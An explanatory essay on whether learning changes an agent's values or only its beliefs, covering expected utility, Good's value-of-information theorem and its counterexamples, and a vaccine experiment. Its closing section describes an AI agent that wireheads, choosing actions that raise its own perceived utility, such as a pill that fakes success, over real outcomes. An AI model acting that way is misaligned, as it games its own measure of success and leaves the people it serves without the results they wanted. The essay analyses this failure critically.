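# Can learning change what an agent values, or only what it believes?

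## Outcomes, utilities and beliefs

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs and values combine in its choices, and of what makes those choices reasonable. An agent is anything able to deliberate and act, usually a person. The standard theory represents beliefs and values with separate sets of numbers, one for how likely the agent thinks things are and another for how much it wants them. Learning changes the first set, but writers disagree about whether it can change the second, partly because they use the word "utility" for different things.

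Suppose an agent wants a friend to recover from an illness and cares about nothing else in the matter. The illness has two strains and two treatments, and the friend can have only one treatment. The agent does not know which strain the friend has but thinks strain 1 is somewhat more likely.

| | Strain 1 (credence 0.6) | Strain 2 (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | cures with probability 0.9 | cures with probability 0.2 |
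| Treatment B | cures with probability 0.3 | cures with probability 0.8 |

An *outcome* is a description of how things turn out that covers everything the agent cares about. This agent has only two outcomes, one in which the friend recovers and one in which the friend does not. An agent that also cared about side effects would have to distinguish more outcomes. Similarly, in Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a prisoner who cares only about their own sentence can describe each outcome by one number of years, while a prisoner who also cares about a partner in crime needs two numbers.

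A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Here recovery gets 1 and non-recovery gets 0. A *credence* is the probability an agent gives to a claim, such as the 0.6 for strain 1. The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's probabilities for them:

EU(A) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62

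EU(B) = 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50

Non-recovery has a utility of 0, so its terms add nothing to the expected utilities. The standard rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, so the agent picks A.

Schwarz points out that the word "expected" is a little misleading. The agent will end up with 1 or 0, never 0.62, just as nobody who rolls a die expects to see its average, 3.5. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) uses almost the same medical example, with a sister and a dose of penicillin, to make the point that utility belongs to outcomes and expected utility belongs to actions. Both are numbers, but they measure different things, so one can't be substituted for the other.

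An agent updates its credences by *conditionalization*, the rule that after learning E, its new credence in X is its old credence in X given E. Suppose that 30% of patients with strain 1 and 90% of patients with strain 2 develop a rash, and that the rash is relevant to the treatments only as evidence of the strain. Before checking for a rash, the agent gives probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 to "strain 1 with a rash" and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 to "strain 2 with a rash". When it sees a rash, its credence in strain 2 rises to 0.36 / (0.18 + 0.36), or two thirds. The expected utility of A falls to about 0.43 and that of B rises to about 0.63, so the agent switches from A to B. Its utilities, 1 for recovery and 0 for non-recovery, do not change.

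### What a utility number measures

In decision theory, the utility of an outcome, as Schwarz defines it, measures how far the agent is motivated to bring that outcome about, whether from appetite, duty, love, fear or any other motive. Until the early twentieth century most writers instead took utility to be a psychological quantity, often pleasure minus pain, and many people still understand the word that way or as a synonym for welfare. On Schwarz's definition, a soldier who knowingly chooses a painful death to save some comrades has a utility function that ranks their survival above the soldier's own comfort. Whether people only ever pursue their own welfare is an empirical question that the definition does not settle. In the example, the friend's recovery would still score 1 even if the agent arranged the treatment, left the country and never heard how the friend got on.

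A ranking of outcomes also isn't enough to justify averaging the numbers assigned to them. If there is a third outcome, in which the friend survives with a lasting weakness, the agent ranks it between the other two. The numbers 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 10 both fit that ranking, but the same gamble would be worse than certain survival with weakness on the first scale and better on the second.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found a way round this in the 1940s. Suppose a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, and can choose either a cup of coffee or a glass that is equally likely to hold tea or milk. Choosing the coffee suggests that the person's preference for coffee over milk is stronger than their preference for tea over coffee. *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* explains that varying the probabilities makes the measurement exact. If the agent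 is indifferent between the lasting weakness for certain and a gamble with a 0.75 chance of full recovery and a 0.25 chance of no recovery, then the weakness has utility 0.75.

This procedure fixes everything about the utilities except their zero point and unit. If we multiply each utility by 4 and add 1, the three outcomes score 5, 4 and 1. Treatment A then has an expected utility of 3.48 and treatment B has 3.00, and the agent's preferences don't change. Von Neumann and Morgenstern mention energy as a physical quantity whose zero point and unit can also be chosen freely. The step from no recovery to the weakness is three times the step from the weakness to full recovery on both scales, so that ratio is meaningful. But saying that full recovery is five times as good as no recovery is meaningless, because that ratio depends on the scale. The utilities of two people can't be compared either,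 because they have no common unit.

So learning has changed an agent's utility function only if it has changed some preference between outcomes, or between gambles on outcomes, and not just the numbers that represent those preferences. With just two outcomes, there is little room for such a change, since the agent can only prefer recovery, prefer non-recovery or be indifferent. With three, the point of indifference could also move, say from 0.75 to 0.6, and that would be a change in what the agent values even if its ranking of the outcomes stayed the same.

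### Why consistent preferences fit this form

So far the example has simply assumed that the agent weighs outcomes by their probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived this from conditions on preferences between lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, if only to find them equally good.
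- Transitivity: an agent that likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a given chance of B is at least as good as the same chance of A, when whatever fills the remaining probability is the same in both.

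An agent meets all four conditions if and only if some utility function exists such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. That function is unique apart from its zero point and unit. When the list of outcomes is finite, the proof starts by giving the worst outcome utility 0 and the best utility 1. By continuity, every other outcome is exactly as good as some gamble between those two, and its utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. By independence, replacing each prize in a lottery with its matching gamble makes the lottery no better or worse for the agent. Every lottery is therefore exactly as good as a gamble between the best and worst outcomes in which the chance of the best equals the lottery's expected utility. *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2018), an entry in a library of computer-checked mathematics, contains a formal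 version of the proof.

The theorem takes probabilities as given, and von Neumann and Morgenstern read them as long-run frequencies. But the agent has no such frequency for its friend's strain. The statistician Leonard Savage closed this gap in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954 (Savage 1972). His framework has three parts, which he introduces with an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, possibly rotten, lies beside it. The *states* of the world are that the egg is good or that it is rotten. The *acts* are to break it into the bowl, to break it into a saucer first, or to throw it away. Each act has a *consequence* in each state. Breaking a good egg into the saucer, for example, leads to a six-egg omelet and a saucer to wash. Formally, an act is a function from states to consequences. Savage thought one might call consequences "states of the person",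 but his examples run from money and health to the well-being of others and the will of God, so a friend's recovery can be a consequence too.

The friend's illness does not quite fit as it stands, because the strain alone does not settle whether a treatment will work. Savage handles this kind of ignorance by including it in the states. "Strain 1, and A would work" has a credence of 0.54, and "strain 1, and A would fail" has 0.06. The corresponding states for strain 2 have 0.08 and 0.32. (Including whether B would work splits each state in two, making eight.) Treatment A leads to recovery in states with a total credence of 0.62, as before.

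Savage proved that if an agent's preferences between acts satisfy six axioms, they determine a single probability function and a utility function that is unique up to zero point and unit. The agent prefers acts with higher expected utility under these functions. Preferences can therefore reveal beliefs. For example, if the agent would rather bet that the friend has strain 1 than bet that the friend has strain 2, and the prize is the same, it presumably thinks strain 1 is more likely.

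The inference works only if the prize is equally welcome whichever strain it is, which Savage assumes as an axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the difficulty with the example of lemonade, which is better on a hot day than on a cold one. The axiom holds in this case only if "lemonade in hot weather" and "lemonade in cold weather" count as different outcomes. Savage's clean separation of belief from value is therefore partly an assumption, and it depends on describing outcomes in enough detail.

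Real people do not always meet the conditions. The best-known example, from the economist Maurice Allais, involves a draw from 100 tickets. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many of the same people prefer 33 tickets that pay $2,500 to 34 tickets that pay $2,400, when all the other tickets pay nothing. The two choices differ only in what 66 of the tickets pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same under either option, so the two preferences together violate independence. No utility function over sums of money fits both. One reply is that "nothing, when I could have had $2,400 for certain" is a worse outcome than plain "nothing". The question of how much of the agent's state of mind belongs in an outcome comes up again in several of the disputes below.

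If an agent meets every axiom, the theorems show only that its preferences can be represented by a probability function and a utility function. Some philosophers have pointed out that these need not match the agent's actual beliefs and desires, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the match to be the best explanation of why the representation works. The theorems also concern preferences at a single time. Savage treated a whole plan, such as "look for a rash, then give B if there is one and A if not", as one act that the agent chooses once, before looking. An agent could satisfy his axioms today and again tomorrow with a different utility function, so the claim that learning leaves the utility function unchanged needs a separate argument.

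### Can information raise utility?

The question runs three others together. A laboratory test that identifies the friend's strain is enough to pull them apart.

Recovery scored 1 as an outcome before the test, and if the agent values nothing else, recovery still scores 1 afterwards, whatever the laboratory reports.

The test result changes the expected utilities. If the test detects strain 1, the expected utility of treatment A rises from 0.62 to 0.9. If it detects strain 2, A falls to 0.2 and B rises to 0.8. In both cases, the agent's best option is then worth more than 0.62.

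Whether the test leads to a better outcome depends on what the agent does with the result. If it finds strain 1, the friend gets treatment A, as they would have anyway, and their chance of a cure is still 0.9. The agent has had good news, but the friend is no better off. If it finds strain 2, the agent switches to B, which raises the friend's chance from 0.2 to 0.8. Expected utility and the friend's chance of a cure can even move in opposite directions. If B cured only half of strain 2 cases, finding strain 2 would lower the agent's best expected utility from 0.62 to 0.5 but raise the friend's chance from 0.2 to 0.5.

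An act with high expected utility can still turn out badly. Schwarz asks students about a doctor who recommends a smallpox vaccine that kills one child in a million, and whose patient is the one who dies. The recommendation was right given what the doctor knew. Joe Carlsmith writes in *On expected utility, part 2* that having acted reasonably is little comfort in such a case, because the actual outcome is what matters.

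On the standard view, learning changes an agent's credences and expected utilities but not its utility function. Rival views differ over what the agent values. Some economists count beliefs and experiences among the things people value, so that hope or dread is part of the outcome. In Richard Jeffrey's theory, the things an agent values are propositions, and their value changes whenever the agent learns something. Some philosophers hold that a desire is a belief about what is good, which would make it subject to evidence like any other belief. Others think experience can change even an agent's most basic preferences without giving the agent new information.

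## The view that learning changes only beliefs

Many economists and decision theorists hold that information can change which action an agent prefers but not what the agent ultimately wants. The case for this view starts from the observation that people want most things as a means to something else.

### Basic and derived preferences

Suppose a person can take one of two lottery tickets and has no reason to favor either. Then they learn this week's winning number and see it on the left ticket. Their credence that the left ticket will win rises from about one in 100,000 to near certainty, and they now strongly prefer it, but they want a winning ticket exactly as much as before.

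The new preference for the left ticket is a *derived preference*, which the person has because of a more basic preference and some belief. The wish to win may itself be derived, for example if the person wants the money for a house. A *basic preference* is not derived from any other. In Savage's framework, the utilities of consequences represent basic preferences and the expected utilities of acts represent derived ones, so conditionalization can change only the derived ones.

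The usual argument that basic preferences exist is that chains of reasons must end. If every preference rested on another, the chain would either go on forever, which no finite mind could manage, or come back to where it started. Someone who prefers philosophy to finance because they prefer thought to money, and prefers thought to money because they prefer philosophy to finance, has not justified either preference. In practice, people reach a preference they hold for no further reason, such as liking the smell of old books more than the smell of perfume.

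The economist Ken Binmore, in *Rational Decisions* (2008), also requires an agent's preferences, its beliefs and its view of what is feasible to be independent of each other. He names this principle after Aesop, whose fox cannot reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. In the medical example, the agent would violate the principle if it cared less about its friend's recovery after hearing that the hospital had run out of treatment A, or if it became more confident of strain 1 just because strain 1 is easier to cure.

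Binmore counts a preference as intrinsic only if nothing the agent could learn would change it. The philosopher Richard Bradley doubts that anyone has preferences like that. People usually want to be rich and healthy, but not if their good fortune would make others envious enough to kill them, and Bradley thinks even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs. A defender of the standard view can reply by describing the outcomes more fully. "Healthy and safe" and "healthy and murdered" are different outcomes, and news about the neighbors changes how likely each one is without changing how much the person wants either. (It is harder to say this about a letter with news of a death that leaves someone with no taste for parties, since the news gives them no reason to dislike parties.)

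This reply is almost too easy to make, because whenever a preference seems to respond to information, a theorist can look for a finer description of the outcomes under which the preference was always derived from more basic ones.

### Explaining changes of taste

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker used this strategy in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They proposed that basic tastes stay the same over time and hardly differ between people, and applied the idea even to cases that look like obvious counterexamples.

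One was heroin addiction. In Stigler and Becker's model, the person wants euphoria throughout and takes heroin to produce it. Each use increases the amount of heroin needed to produce the same euphoria in future. If the person's demand for euphoria hardly falls as this happens, they will take more and more heroin. This can look like a new and overwhelming taste, but they want euphoria no more at the end than they did at the start.

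They treated fashion in a similar way. People who wore jackets with shoulder pads in the 1980s later stopped wanting them, and it is hard to see what they had learned about shoulder pads. Stigler and Becker argued that people want social distinction, and that clothes provide it only while they are new in a way that others are about to approve of. A constant desire for distinction therefore keeps changing which jackets people prefer.

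This kind of explanation is worth trying first because economists who can say "tastes changed" whenever a prediction fails can explain anything after the fact. Holding tastes fixed forces them to look for a change in prices, skills or information, and the fashion example suggests that they will often find one.

A stable-taste model also relies on things nobody observes, such as a person's capacity to produce euphoria. If theorists may invent hidden commodities and decide how past behavior affects their cost, they can fit nearly any pattern of choices, including patterns that came from a change of taste. Bradley makes this objection, noting that the beliefs needed to hold tastes constant may be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace. Franz Dietrich and Christian List add that the agent in such a model needs beliefs and preferences about a much larger set of finely described alternatives,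 which is not very plausible as psychology. Heroin is also an awkward example for Stigler and Becker because it acts directly on the brain. If preferences are states of the brain, it would be surprising if heroin never changed a basic preference.

So if a stable-taste model fits someone's behavior, that is weak evidence that their tastes are stable. The evidence is stronger if someone can measure the hidden commodity separately, or if the model predicts something new. A more modest version of the standard view is easier to defend. On this version, drugs, growing up or grief may change basic preferences, but learning a fact never gives an agent a *reason* to change them. Information then matters to a rational agent only through the agent's beliefs, and we can calculate exactly how much that information can be worth.

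### Information that comes too late to use

Suppose the friend has already received treatment A and cannot have another treatment. The laboratory now offers to identify the strain. As before, the result would move the expected utility of A from 0.62 to either 0.9 or 0.2. The agent gives these possibilities probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so the average is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

which is where it started. The agent can hope for good news but cannot expect to gain from the test. Checking for a rash would be no different. There is a 0.54 chance of a rash, which would lower the expected utility of A to about 0.43, and a 0.46 chance of no rash, which would raise it to about 0.84. These also average 0.62.

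The general proof takes one line. Let P(S) be the agent's credence in state S, P(E) its probability for test result E, and U(a, S) the utility of act a in state S. After result E, the expected utility of a is the sum of P(S | E) × U(a, S) over all the states. Averaging this over the possible results gives

Σ_E P(E) Σ_S P(S | E) U(a, S) = Σ_S U(a, S) Σ_E P(S and E) = Σ_S P(S) U(a, S)

The first step holds because P(E) × P(S | E) is the probability of S and E together. The second step adds up those probabilities over every possible result, which gives P(S). The right-hand side is the expected utility of the act a before the test. No test, however accurate, can be expected to raise the expected utility of a fixed act.

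A rule about credences underlies this. In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms shows that an agent's credence today should equal the average of the credences it might have after learning, weighted by how likely it thinks each is. If the agent were certain that tomorrow's test would raise its credence in strain 1 to 0.9, its credence should already be 0.9. The rule applies only to changes of belief that the agent regards as learning. Ulysses expects the sirens' song to make him stop believing that the rocks are dangerous, but this gives him no reason to doubt that they are dangerous now, because he does not regard the song as evidence about the rocks.

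### Information that can change a choice

Now suppose the result arrives before treatment, so the agent can give A for strain 1 and B for strain 2. The expected utility of testing first is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.54 + 0.32 = 0.86

The *value of information* is the rise in expected utility from being able to learn something before choosing. Here it is 0.86 − 0.62 = 0.24. All of it comes from strain 2, the only case in which the test changes the treatment. Strain 2 has a probability of 0.4, and switching to B raises the chance of a cure by 0.6 in that case, which gives 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

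The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in a three-page note in 1967. According to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about a bet on a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride, and another given that fact and many others. If probability is just a logical relation between a claim and some evidence, both numbers are correct. Ayer asked why anyone should then prefer to bet using the one based on more evidence.

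Good's answer was that a coherent agent expects to choose at least as well with more evidence as with less. Let EU(a | E) be the expected utility of act a after result E. An agent that chooses now has to pick a single act for all the possible results, so the best it can do is

max_a Σ_E P(E) EU(a | E)

By the proof above, this is just the ordinary expected utility of its best act. An agent that learns first can pick a different act for each result, so it can expect

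Σ_E P(E) max_a EU(a | E)

Call the act that the agent would choose now a\*. Whatever the result, a\* is still available, so the best act after that result is at least as good as a\*. The second quantity therefore can't be smaller than the first. The difference between them is

Σ_E P(E) [max_a EU(a | E) − EU(a\* | E)]

The bracket is positive for any result that makes some other act better than a\*. It is zero for any result that leaves a\* among the best acts, even if the result makes the agent more confident in choosing a\*. Free information is therefore valuable exactly when the agent thinks it might lead to a better choice.

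Several people reached this result, or something close to it, before Good. Savage proved a version in 1954. In 1931 the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument about repeated bets, which Torsell says philosophers later neglected. Frank Ramsey (1990) also proved that an agent can expect to benefit from free information, in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note he wrote in the 1920s but never published.

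Learning helps only in expectation because true evidence can mislead, as Pettigrew (2024) points out in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*. Suppose the agent can check for a rash but has no laboratory test. There is a 0.18 chance that the friend has strain 1 with a rash, in which case the rash makes the agent switch from A to B and lowers the friend's chance of a cure from 0.9 to 0.3. There is a 0.36 chance that the friend has strain 2 with a rash, in which case the same switch raises the chance of a cure from 0.2 to 0.8. A third of the switches are mistakes, but checking still raises the friend's overall chance of a cure by (0.36 − 0.18) × 0.6 = 0.108, from 0.62 to 0.728.

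The laboratory test is worth more than the rash, at 0.86 against 0.728. No agent making any decision about the strain should prefer the rash, because anyone who knows the strain can imitate it with a random device that comes up "rash" 30% of the time for strain 1 and 90% of the time for strain 2. The mathematician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that one experiment is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem if and only if adding random noise to the first experiment's results can reproduce the second's.

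Many pairs of experiments can't be ranked this way. Suppose half of strain 2 patients have a certain blood marker and no strain 1 patients do. With a credence of 0.6 in strain 1, testing for the marker gives an expected utility of 0.74, slightly better than checking for a rash. With a credence of 0.5, the marker gives 0.70 and the rash gives 0.73. So which of two tests is more valuable often depends on who is asking and what they have to decide.

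### When free information does harm

Good's theorem applies only to free information, and medical tests often aren't free in this sense because they delay treatment. If waiting for the laboratory reduced every cure rate by 30%, the expected utility of testing would fall from 0.86 to 0.602, and it would be better to give A at once. Skyrms notes that even free information becomes harmful if there is no end to it, because an agent that always waited for the next observation would never act.

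Observing must also leave the situation as it was. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When the time comes to use it, he says he is sure it is dry because he lit it earlier to check.

The agent also has to trust its future self to update correctly and then choose the best act. The proof uses the same utilities before and after the observation, and *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* includes among its assumptions that the agent's basic desires do not change. If learning the strain also made the agent want its friend not to recover, it would choose the worse treatment each time, and the friend's chance of a cure would be 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.26. An agent that expected this would do better to stay ignorant. So the theorem cannot prove the standard view, because it assumes that learning does not change the utility function.

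A less obvious assumption is that the possible pieces of evidence do not overlap. Pettigrew describes an agent that thinks positions 1 to 4 on a ring are equally likely. Looking narrows the possibilities to three, the true position and its two neighbors. The agent can bet on odd or on even, gaining 4 units of utility if it is right and losing 6 if it is wrong. Without looking, it would decline both bets. If the position is 2, it learns "1, 2 or 3", gives odd a probability of two thirds, bets on odd and loses. It also makes a losing bet at every other position, so looking guarantees a loss of 6. An agent that reasoned about why it had received that evidence could work out the exact position, but this agent conditionalizes only on the evidence itself.

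#### Predictors and other people

The theorem can also fail when the agent's choice is evidence about the state of the world. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor who is usually right has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected it to take both. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by how well things are likely to go given that the agent performs it, so it recommends taking only the opaque box. Suppose the agent may first look inside the opaque box for free, and the predictor is just as accurate about people who get this offer. After looking, the agent would take both boxes whatever it saw, because doing so adds $1,000. Looking is therefore evidence that the opaque box is empty, so an agent that follows evidential decision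 theory declines to look.

Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by what it would bring about. Skyrms argues that Good's theorem holds under this theory, but *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes cases in which the theorem seems to fail there too. In one of them, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes the agent would take without advice, and has put $1 in that box. Without advice, the agent is therefore certain to get $1. Someone then offers it a note that names the box with the money and is 90% likely to be right. An agent that reads the note will follow it and can expect only $0.90.

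Even without a predictor, free information can take away an agent's options if other people can react to what the agent knows. Two farmers who face the same risk of hail might agree to share each other's losses. But if one of them has seen a free forecast and the other knows this, the other may suspect a trick and refuse.

#### Caution about risk

Other exceptions come from agents that do not maximize expected utility. Lara Buchak's theory lets an agent give extra weight to the worst outcomes. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), she argues that for some agents the risk of misleading evidence outweighs the gains from good evidence. In *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (2019), Campbell-Moore and Salow give an example based on the Allais choices, with 100 equally likely tickets.

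| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Risky option | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

On Buchak's theory, an agent evaluates an option by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(x) = x, this is ordinary expected utility. Suppose instead that r(x) = x² and each dollar is worth one unit of utility. The safe option is worth 1,000. The risky option is worth 0 + 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000 = 990.1, so the agent prefers the safe one.

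Before choosing, the agent can find out for free whether its ticket is one of the first 11. If it is, the risky option is then worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about 1,653, and the agent will switch to it. If it is not, both options pay $1,000. Looking therefore amounts to taking the risky option, which the agent currently thinks is worse, so it prefers not to look. An agent that maximized expected utility would value the risky option at 1,090 and choose it from the start.

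According to Campbell-Moore and Salow, Peter Wakker showed in 1988 that the problem affects every theory that allows violations of the sure-thing principle. Roughly, this principle requires an agent to prefer one option now if it would prefer that option whichever way some question turned out. A cautious agent can avoid the problem by making a plan before it looks at the evidence and sticking to it, but only if it can still follow the plan once it no longer prefers it.

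Imprecise credences cause a similar problem. Some philosophers represent an agent that has very little evidence with a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 2008 that such agents may want to avoid free information. Suppose an agent judges bets by their worst average result over its range of probabilities, and is offered a bet on a fair coin that wins $3 on heads and loses $1 on tails. The average result is a gain of $1, so the agent accepts. Now let X be an obscure claim to which the agent gives every probability from 0 to 1. Before the bet, the agent can learn whether "the coin landed heads" and "X is true" have the same truth value. Whatever the answer, its probability for heads will then also range from 0 to 1. The worst average result becomes a loss of $1, so the agent will turn down a bet that it now thinks is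 worth taking.

Some people see these cases as objections to the decision theories involved, and others conclude that avoiding evidence can be reasonable. Both conclusions are compatible with the view that learning changes only beliefs, because the agents' utilities never change in the cases of the ring, the boxes, the tickets and the coin. The agents avoid information because of what they or others would do with it. The standard view is harder to defend when knowing something is pleasant or painful in itself, as when someone learns who the villain is before reading a crime novel.

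### How vaccine preferences followed beliefs in Taiwan

If preferences between actions are derived, they should change when the relevant beliefs change. Lin and Tung (2026) tested this in *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update*, an experiment on COVID-19 vaccines in Taiwan in November 2021, when many people had not yet chosen a second dose. They recruited people through Facebook advertisements and received 1,066 complete responses. Their main analysis of preferences covers 632 people, each of whom rated five vaccines.

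Participants first estimated how well each vaccine prevented illness and hospitalization, and how often it caused adverse events. They also rated how much they wanted each vaccine, from 0 to 100. Then they ranked the vaccines by how much they wanted to read about them and selected up to three reports. The researchers randomly assigned people to receive the reports they had selected, the reports on their top three vaccines whether or not they had selected them, or three reports chosen at random. Afterwards everyone answered the original questions again. This design shows how people react to information they did not ask for, which researchers can't normally observe.

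People mostly chose to read about vaccines they already thought were effective. This is roughly what the theory of the value of information predicts, because a report on a vaccine that someone has almost ruled out is unlikely to change their decision. Preferences also moved with beliefs. A ten-point rise in a vaccine's believed protection against hospitalization went with a rise of 1.1 points in how much people wanted it, and the same rise in its believed rate of adverse events went with a fall of about half a point. These are correlations, since the researchers randomized the reports and not the beliefs.

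The randomized comparison shows a small effect. Receiving a report on a vaccine that people had chosen to read about raised its preference rating by 2.77 points, with a standard error of 1.02. Reports on vaccines they had not chosen had no clear effect. When people had said they would never take a vaccine, receiving a report they had chosen reduced refusals by an estimated 18 percentage points, but the standard error was almost 10, so this could be chance.

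One result fits badly with Binmore's principle. People changed their beliefs more in response to reports they had selected, even after Lin and Tung allowed for how surprising the report was. The extra change was about 3 points for efficacy and 4 for protection against hospitalization, but it was clear only when the report was better than people had expected. Lin and Tung take this as a sign of motivated reasoning, in which what people want to be true affects what they come to believe.

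The experiment supports the claim that people's preferences between vaccines depend partly on their beliefs about the vaccines. It provides much less evidence about whether those preferences depend on anything else that changed. Ratings moved by 10 points on average, up or down, and the model that included changes in belief accounted for only about 5% of the variation. The rest could come from careless answers or from beliefs the survey did not cover. Reading about side effects may also have made some people care more about them, which would be a change in what they value, but the survey had no question that could detect this.

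## Why an agent with a goal in the world refuses a pill that makes it believe the goal is met

A *belief pill* is an imagined pill that makes an agent believe it has achieved its goal but does nothing to achieve it. If learning affects an agent's choices only through its beliefs, it may seem that the agent could get what it wants by changing those beliefs directly, as the pill does.

Suppose that while the agent is on its way to arrange its friend's treatment, someone offers it the pill. If the agent takes it, it will be certain that the friend has recovered, so it will turn round and go home. Without treatment, the friend has a 0.1 chance of recovering.

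| | Chance that the friend recovers | Agent's average later credence that the friend has recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Give treatment A | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Take the belief pill | 0.1 | 1 |

The agent would feel more successful after the pill than after either treatment. But it has to choose using its current beliefs, and it currently believes that the pill would leave its friend with a 0.1 chance of recovering. The pill's expected utility is therefore 0.1, which is less than 0.62, so the agent refuses. The right-hand column doesn't enter the calculation because this agent cares only about whether its friend recovers.

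If the friend has already had treatment A and nobody can do anything more, the pill makes no difference to the friend. The expected utility is 0.62 with or without it, so the agent has no reason to take the pill or avoid it. The agent does have a reason to avoid it if something useful can still be done. Suppose a second treatment saves half of the patients for whom A fails. An agent that monitors its friend can ask for this treatment if A fails, which raises the total chance of recovery to 0.62 + 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.81. An agent that took the pill is already certain of the recovery, so later evidence can't change its mind. It never asks for the second treatment, and the chance stays at 0.62.

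A contributor to the forum thread *Molly the Mathematician* makes a similar point with a phone call. Someone wants their mother to stay in good health, and their father calls to say that she has died. If the desire was about the mother, it failed when she died, and the call only changed what her child believed. Taking a belief pill is like arranging never to get the call, since neither changes whether the mother is alive.

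### How the pill differs from evidence

A follow-up examination could also make the agent confident that its friend has recovered, and the agent would be glad of that result. The difference is that the result depends on whether the friend has recovered. Suppose the examination reports a recovery for 95% of patients who have recovered and 5% of those who have not. If the friend went untreated and the examination reports a recovery, the agent's credence should rise from 0.1 to

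(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.095 / 0.14 ≈ 0.68

The pill produces certainty whether or not the friend has recovered. If the agent conditionalizes in advance on "the pill will make me certain", its credence becomes

(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.1

which is where it started. The agent knows that its later credence will be 1, but its present credence stays at 0.1. Skyrms's averaging rule doesn't forbid this, because the agent no more regards the effect of the pill as learning than Ulysses does the effect of the sirens' song. (To work, the pill must also prevent the agent from reasoning this way afterwards. An agent that remembered taking it would have good grounds to distrust its own certainty.)

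### Expected utility and expected perception of utility

A programmer could build an agent that would take the pill. In *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility*, JGWeissman (2010) imagines programming an agent with a function, CalculateUtility, that works out the utility of the world from what the agent currently knows. The agent could use this function to make decisions in two ways. The first is to choose the action after which it expects CalculateUtility to return the highest number. The second is to predict the results of each action and run CalculateUtility on those predictions now.

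JGWeissman then gives the agent two options. Option A makes it believe that the world has utility uFA, when the true utility is uTA. Option B brings about a world with utility uB, where uTA < uB < uFA. The first program compares uFA with uB and picks A, while the second compares uTA with uB and picks B. In the medical example, uTA is 0.1, uB is 0.62 and uFA is 1, so the first program takes the pill and the second gives the treatment. JGWeissman describes the second as maximizing expected utility, and the first as maximizing the expected perception of it.

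A designer could easily miss the flaw in the first program, because the two programs usually agree. Conditionalization doesn't change an act's expected utility on average, so an agent running the first program would behave well until it met an option that changed its beliefs in some other way.

Programmers call this kind of failure *wireheading*, after experiments in which rats with wires in the pleasure centers of their brains kept pressing a button and refused food. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that an agent that behaves like this still has its original goal, but its designers were wrong about what that goal was. The agent wanted a high number in its own memory, and the result in the world that its designers thought it wanted was only a means to that.

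### The robot that collects stamps

One might object that the second program is impossible, because an agent has access only to its own beliefs and never to the world itself. An allegory answers this objection. Some naïve philosophers find a robot that always chooses whichever option will leave it with the most stamps. They then discover that a computer in its head controls it, and that this computer builds its model of the world from only a few sensors. The philosophers conclude that the robot can't be trying to get stamps, since the stamps are outside its head, and that it must be trying to raise a stamp counter in its memory.

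The robot's program has no special access to the counter. The counter is a physical part of the machine, the stamps are physical objects nearby, and the program can affect either one by sending the right signals. The first mistake here is to imagine a little observer inside the robot who can see the counter directly but has to guess about the stamps.

The second mistake is to explain choice in terms of choice, which is like saying a wall is red because it is made of tiny red atoms. How the robot can choose to have a higher counter is just as puzzling as how it can choose to have more stamps. A real explanation would say that the program builds a model from its sensor data, predicts how many stamps each available action would lead to, and outputs the action with the highest prediction. The program can do all of this without the stamps being inside the robot's head.

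Someone could also build a robot that picks whichever action it predicts will make its counter highest, so the philosophers' theory can be tested. Given a choice between one stamp and an extra ten on its counter with no stamps, that robot would take the ten. The robot in the story takes the stamp, even when the alternative is to set its counter to the maximum. The philosophers respond by inventing a second, hidden counter that measures how satisfying it is to refuse such offers. They can always do this, but the hidden counter adds no predictions to those we already get from "it wants stamps".

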